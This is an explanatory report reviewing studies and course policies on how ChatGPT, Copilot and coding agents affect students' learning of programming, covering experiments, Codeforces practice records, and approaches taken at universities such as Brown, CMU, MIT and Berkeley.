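Being able to copy and paste was enough to change how students used ChatGPT in the German experiments. In the first experiment, the lab's computers blocked copying and pasting, which Lehmann and colleagues had not intended, so students had to retype anything they sent to ChatGPT or took from it. In the second experiment, copying worked. The average number of messages rose from 4.5 to 7.7, and the share that asked for a solution rose from 42% to 64%, while requests for explanations stayed about as frequent. Students in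 the second experiment sent 42% of their requests for solutions before trying the question.

Lehmann and colleagues distinguish between asking AI for answers, which substitutes for a student's own effort, and asking it for explanations, which complements that effort. ChatGPT users who could copy and paste got through 1.7 more practice questions than those who could not. But among students who got equally far in the practice questions, those who could copy and paste solved 1.4 fewer questions on the final test. The researchers conclude that students who ask for solutions cover more topics but understand each one less, and that these effects roughly cancel out.

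That conclusion depends on a questionable adjustment for students' progress through the practice questions. Without the adjustment, being able to copy made no significant difference to results on the final test. A question that ChatGPT solved still counts as covered, so a student who reached question 18 by copying its answers has done less practice than one who reached it alone. Comparing the two as if they had made equal progress will make the first look worse at understanding. The New South Wales researchers did not adjust for time because of the same problem.

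Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 students in two graduate Python courses at a Dutch university in 2023. They could not see who used ChatGPT, so they had it generate 50 answers to each homework question and measured how closely each student's code matched the nearest one. Students whose earlier code looked more like ChatGPT's got lower marks on later questions.

Weaker students might have copied more, so the researchers also used ChatGPT's outages, which cut off access at times unrelated to students' ability. By this estimate, each earlier answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered later marks by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because ten exact copies, in place of ten answers of average similarity, would lower a student's later marks by about a third of the full mark, in courses where the average was 0.95. The later questions were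 also homework, so they did not test students working unaided.

In the lab, students who already knew more before the lesson gained more from ChatGPT than those who knew less. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 24 students at McGill University in Montreal (*Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities*). ChatGPT helped beginners most with finishing the task, but they often could not explain the solution. Each group had only six students, so the study adds little evidence.

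In most studies of styles of use, including Anthropic's trial, people chose their own style. Contractor and Reyes list six stronger experiments, which gave learners the same AI tool and randomly steered some toward using it to support their own work. Steering raised later test scores in four of them. This is the best available evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn. However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) notes that experimenters can assign a tool or an instruction but can't control how much of the thinking a student does. One student can click through hints without thinking, while another can take a full solution and check every line.

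None of these experiments gave programming students a coding agent. The three trials that Fan ranks as the strongest evidence did not use one either. Balepur and colleagues used one, but they had no group without AI. No trial seems to have compared learners using an agent with learners using no AI and then tested both groups unaided.

### Practice records from Codeforces

Lab experiments last an hour or two, or at most a few weeks, but Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practice on puzzle-like problems and enter contests that give them a chess-style rating. The site does not restrict AI when users practice. It announced a ban on AI in contests in September 2024 but has no way to enforce it.

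The records do not show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from how people submitted their practice solutions. Someone working alone usually submits a program, reads the verdict, finds the bug and tries again, often several times. A program written by AI often passes at once, and when it fails, the user may be unable to fix it quickly because they did not write it. Yao therefore measured how many problems users solved at the first attempt, how many attempts a solved problem took, and how often they retried within 30 minutes of a failure. Yao combined these measures into a score that is higher when practice looks more like AI use.

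Yao then compared each user's average rating before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, controlling for the earlier rating. Only 6,690 users had practiced enough after the release to be included. Of these, 5,283 had no link to the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI and supervise their finals in person. In this group, users whose score was one SD higher gained about 18 fewer rating points, a modest difference of about 6% of the average 300-point gain.

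Among the 1,407 users who had reached one of the two contests, Yao found no significant association. The proposed explanation uses a simple model where unaided skill is z = L(e, a), with e a person's effort in practice and a their use of AI. AI makes effort more productive, but L(0, a) = 0, so a person who makes no effort gains no skill however much AI they use. The same high score can therefore come from someone who practices hard with AI or someone who lets it do the work. Codeforces has both kinds of users, while supervised qualifying rounds keep out those who let AI do the work.

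Some details fit this account. Among people who entered their first rated contest before 2019, the score was not significantly associated with rating gains in either group. The association was strongest among people who started after GitHub Copilot came out in June 2021 and who never reached the supervised contests. Among the 67 collegiate finalists who also started after Copilot's release, those whose practice had shifted furthest toward the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved somewhat more problems, though this result is borderline (p = 0.055).

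Yao, with good reason, does not interpret the 18 points as an effect of AI. The practice pattern was already changing before ChatGPT and did not jump when it came out. Newer users solved more problems on the first attempt than the oldest group did, except on the easiest problems, where AI should help most. People who pick problems that are easy for them would show the same pattern without using AI, and would probably also improve slowly. Because Codeforces contests are unsupervised, the ratings may also partly reflect who used AI well during them.

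The lack of an association among the finalists is no more certain. The estimate for them is so imprecise that their loss could be nearly as large as the other group's. More of them had stopped practicing by the time Yao measured the pattern (43%, against 34% of the others), and when Yao loosened the activity requirement, a significant negative association appeared among them as well. Finalists may differ in talent and training, and a student who expects a supervised contest has a strong reason to keep practicing properly. Yao's records cannot show whether the qualifying rounds screened out people who had relied on AI or whether the prospect of those rounds changed how people practiced.

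## How introductory courses have responded and what teachers disagree about

In early 2023, Sam Lau and Philip Guo interviewed 20 teachers of introductory programming from nine countries about Copilot and ChatGPT. Many planned immediate steps to discourage cheating, such as making exams count for more, but they disagreed about the longer term. Some wanted to ban the tools and keep teaching the fundamentals, while others wanted to teach students to use them because students would need them at work. Many courses have since moved toward adopting the tools. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an introductory course on artificial intelligence whose policy did not mention AI tools in 2023 and required students to use them by 2026.

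Policies still vary from one classroom to the next. In *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), a small survey, 83% of faculty allowed AI for activities they chose, 17% banned it, and nobody allowed it without restriction. Universities give programming teachers little help with these decisions. *Silent on Code?* (2026) reviews the AI guidance of 27 Canadian institutions and finds no advice on assessing programming in any of their core documents. Most of the policies teachers have developed themselves fall into four positions, and some courses combine them.

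### Foundations before AI

An, Baumer and other faculty at liberal arts colleges argued in a 2026 paper that students should build foundations before they use AI. Others who hold this view compare this to learning multiplication tables before using a calculator, and some would keep AI out of the first two years of a computer science degree.

The best argument for this order is that people need to know how to do a task to notice when an AI has done it wrong. Cetinkaya-Rundel (2026), who thinks students should still learn to do such tasks themselves, gives an example from data science. One file lists 102 students, another holds 203 scores, and the task is to make a single table of the listed students and their scores. There are several ways to join two tables, and the wrong one can add people who are not in the class or drop students who have no score. The code still runs, and the result looks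 normal. A student who has joined tables by hand knows to count the rows afterwards. The debugging gap in Anthropic's trial gives this argument some support, although the participants could already program.

In *Foundations Before Tools*, Misir (2026) describes having students at Duke Kunshan University in China solve problems on paper before they write code. In weekly project meetings, Misir used to ask students what they had done and now asks why they chose a particular algorithm. Misir also planned a short course built around working with AI, so this version of the position favors delaying the tools, not rejecting them.

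Critics reply that students have to stay long enough to benefit. In a traditional degree, each course prepares students for the next. According to Shehu's *Computing after Code*, students who asked what the material was for kept hearing that they would find out later, and many left. Enforcement is also difficult, because beginners do much of their practice at home and software for detecting AI use is quite unreliable, according to a report by MIT (2026).

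None of the experiments described so far compared teaching one group the foundations first with giving another group AI from the start. Lehmann and colleagues found that students who knew more before a lesson gained more from ChatGPT. This fits the argument for delaying AI, but it doesn't show that a delay would help beginners.

### AI from the first week

Leo Porter and Daniel Zingaro designed an introductory course around Copilot, and the University of California, San Diego, first taught it in fall 2023. The course spent less time on syntax and on writing programs from scratch. Students learned to explain code, test it, and break a large problem into functions small enough for an AI to write. They also completed three open-ended projects that were ambitious for a first course, in data science, image processing and game design.

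That ambition is the main appeal of these courses. *Updated course uses AI to make computer science more accessible* describes how two professors at the University of Oregon rebuilt an entry-level class on similar lines, so that students could leave details such as syntax to AI and cover more ground. But the San Diego team's report on its first course relied on an end-of-term survey, in which students said they appreciated learning with AI. The report is evidence that such a course is workable and that students like it, but it does not show how much they could do without AI compared with students in a conventional course.

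Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026), in *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era*, go further and want introductory courses to become early courses in software engineering. They describe a coding agent as a "flaky compiler". An ordinary compiler translates a programming language into machine instructions and preserves the program's meaning. An agent translates English into running code, but English is ambiguous, and the same prompt can produce a very different program each time. The agent fills in whatever the student leaves open. Students who work this way need to specify exactly what they want and test whether they got it, skills that degrees usually teach in later years.

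Fisler and colleagues also think agents let beginners learn topics that used to be too advanced for them. User interface design was one such topic, because interfaces were hard to program. Now a novice can generate an interface in moments, watch classmates struggle with it, and revise it several times. But Fisler and colleagues concede that the field knows little about how to teach software engineering to novices.

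Brown University's *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026) describes Agentic Studio, a spring 2026 course in which the professors tried out some of these ideas. About 80 students applied for roughly 20 places, and everyone admitted had taken at least one computer science course. The first task was to have Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write an upside-down version of Tetris in which the pieces rise from the bottom. AI can program ordinary Tetris in seconds, but the reversed game came out full of small errors. Students had to defend their code in reviews and explain what they had contributed to each project.

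Brown University gives no measurements of what the students learned. Their ability to find Claude's mistakes is also weak evidence about novices, because they could already program. Fisler planned a separate experimental course for novices in fall 2026.

### Tutors that give hints

Some teachers prefer to change the AI tool students use and keep the syllabus as it is. In 2023, David Malan's introductory course at Harvard, CS50, introduced a chatbot that guides students toward a solution without giving it to them. The course also prohibited students from using ChatGPT or Copilot. With this kind of tutor, students can get help at any hour and still do the work themselves.

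The best-known evidence comes from school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with an AI tutor that gave hints, and the rest without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, the tutor group scored about the same as students who had practiced without AI, and the chatbot group scored 17% lower than those students.

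So the tutor avoided the harm, but students who had more than doubled their practice scores with it did no better on the exam. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of hints, because teachers had given the tutor the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, while the plain chatbot often got the answer wrong. In the Munich trial, programming students with a hint-giving tutor likewise learned about as much as students with ChatGPT or no AI.

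In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a team at Tsinghua University compared three AI tools for learning competitive programming, all running on the same model. One was an unrestricted chatbot and another a tutor that withheld complete solutions. The third was the team's own system, which also withheld solutions but included a workbench where students wrote, ran and debugged code. A week after the training, the students attempted two new problems.

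| Tool | Students | Average score out of 100 | Problems substantially solved, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's system with workbench | 19 | 68.0 | 1.11 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 17 | 61.5 | 0.76 |
| Tutor that withheld solutions | 18 | 49.8 | 0.50 |

The differences in scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Two experts graded the code for the last column without knowing which tool each student had used, and in their grades the team's system did significantly better than the tutor (p = 0.024).

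Because every group used AI, the trial cannot show whether any of these tools is better than no AI. The results also include only students who completed the whole program. Students had to solve each training problem in full before moving on, so the three tools may have led different kinds of students to drop out.

Even so, the tutor's last place casts some doubt on the idea that withholding the answer is enough. If the result holds up in a larger trial, it would suggest that beginners also need to run and repair their own code, which agrees with Shen and Tamkin's explanation of why people learn from errors. Hint-giving tutors are also easy to bypass, since a student who gets tired of hints can open ChatGPT in another tab.

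### AI for practice, exams without it

*How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes an upper-level course at Carnegie Mellon University on building software around machine learning, with 100 to 170 students. Students may use AI for everything except written and oral exams, and they don't have to disclose it. Kästner doubts that teachers could police AI use and thinks students need to learn to use it responsibly anyway. Learning to write code is not one of the course's goals, and Kästner expects that an introductory course would have to change its goals much more.

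Nearly every assignment used to include a written reflection, but AI can now produce these. Instead, each student has a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant after every assignment. The conversation is pass or fail and worth 20% of the points. Quite a few students fail the first time, but they can try again without penalty. They can prepare answers with AI, but they also have to answer follow-up questions.

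Kästner acknowledges that AI has pushed the course toward a few big exams, although research on teaching favors frequent, low-stakes work with feedback. Some students submitted AI-generated work without thinking, waited for the graders to find its faults, and then resubmitted, so resubmissions now carry a 10% penalty. Kästner does not want to go as far as the German courses of his student days, in which a single exam decided the whole grade and 50% to 80% of students failed or dropped out.

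Staff time is another obstacle. In an introductory course with 1,000 students, one round of 15-minute conversations would take 250 hours, not counting retries. Supervised written exams take less staff time. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) describes a Python course for 217 students who had already taken one introductory class. They could use AI on homework if they disclosed it, but took two supervised midterms without it.

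MIT's committee agreed that courses need to change. Higher Ed Dive reported its finding that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum. In *AI and education*, MIT's president, Kornbluth (2026), listed rethinking how teachers assess learning among the changes this requires. The committee distinguished first-year students still building basic skills from doctoral students using AI in a field they know deeply. It did not conclude that every course should allow AI for practice, and its sample policies range from unrestricted use to a complete ban. In *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026), MIT's leaders passed on the committee's recommendation that every class post a clear policy and give reasons for it.

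American high schools have a related policy in AP Computer Science Principles, an introductory course that can earn students college credit. Under the College Board's *2025-26 Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Tools and Other Services*, students may use AI to understand coding principles and to help develop and debug code. They must review and understand any code they write with AI and be ready to explain it on the final exam. The exam includes two written questions about the program each student submitted, according to the College Board's *Exam Overview*.

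Students can see an excerpt of their own code when they answer these questions, so the exam tests whether they can explain code, which is easier than writing it again. The College Board revised the project in 2023–24 after considering the implications of ChatGPT, and it plans a larger revision for 2027–28. In *AP CSP 27-28 Course Updates*, a notice from the curriculum company CodeHS, Gotsch expects the larger revision to add material about AI and a project on designing with it. The course and exam framework will stay the same in 2026–27.

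### The failure rate at Berkeley

An exam can reveal that students have learned little, but often too late to help them. The student newspaper *The Daily Californian* reported that more than 35% of students failed CS 10, an introductory course at the University of California, Berkeley, in spring 2026, compared with under 10% in recent semesters. Dan Garcia, who has long taught the course, blamed both students' reliance on AI and weak preparation in mathematics.

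Relying on AI could well produce this result. A student whose homework passes every test has little reason to ask for help, and Garcia has described empty office hours. Attendance at office hours and study groups has also fallen at MIT, according to The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*.

The mathematics explanation is credible too. *Why Can't College Students Do Middle School Math?* quotes an official report from UC San Diego, where the number of new students with mathematics skills below high school level rose nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, about one in twelve new students were below middle school level. Berkeley admits different students, so these figures show only that a similar decline is possible at Berkeley.

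Neither cause obviously explains a sudden jump, because ChatGPT had been available for more than three years and students' mathematics had presumably been getting worse for some time. Better coding agents might explain the timing, but so might a harder exam, stricter grading or a change in who enrolled. The two causes may also be connected, since students who arrive unprepared have more reason to rely on AI.

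The size of the change is another reason for caution. If course scores followed a bell curve and the pass mark stayed the same, a rise in failures from 10% to 35% would mean that the average score fell by about 0.9 SD. That is more than the 0.74 SD gap in Anthropic's trial, even though the class average includes students who hardly used AI. A drop this large probably had more than one cause, although a semester of copied homework may harm learning more than half an hour with an assistant.

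A June 2026 study by Rismanchian and colleagues, described by FutureEd, shows what better evidence would look like. The researchers used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, to compare word problems, which are easy to hand to ChatGPT, with graphing problems, which are not. After ChatGPT came out, students got more word problems right when unsupervised but did worse on them in supervised exams. Their performance on graphing problems did not decline, though weaker preparation would be expected to lower it too. The researchers could not see who used AI, but they could rule out many other explanations. A failure rate cannot rule these out because it combines every topic and every student into one number.

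### Whether to teach writing code by hand

These policies reflect a disagreement about what beginners should learn. Agents now write much of the code that programmers used to write by hand. Fisler and colleagues expect trained people to stand out through "the ability to stand behind the products they produce", meaning they can assure others that a program is correct, secure and usable. They argue that this will require people to study more computer science than before. Those who would teach foundations first also want graduates who can specify and check programs. The dispute is over whether students can learn to do that without writing much code themselves.

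This looks possible in the user interface example because people can find many of an interface's faults by using it. Using a badly joined table doesn't expose its faults in the same way, so someone has to suspect a fault before testing for it. Beginners probably learn to suspect such faults only by making similar mistakes themselves. Advay Bajaj, a Brown student who had studied programming before taking the course, noticed that Claude's code often worked but would be hard to extend later.

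The comparison with compilers has a similar difficulty. Programmers could stop reading compilers' machine code because compilers became reliable. While agents remain unreliable, someone has to check their output, and reading the code is one of the main ways to do that. As agents improve, this argument for writing code by hand will weaken, and more of the work will be deciding what to ask for.

*Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) describes one way this might happen: formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, so nobody has to judge the code by reading it. But the specification must still be right. A proof that P4's program in the 2024 lab study counted even numbers correctly would not have revealed that P4 was solving the wrong problem.

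Some regular practice without AI may be enough for beginners, so teachers may not have to choose between having students write every program by hand and having them write none. It seemed to be enough for the children in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment who changed Codex's programs by hand, though those programs were small.
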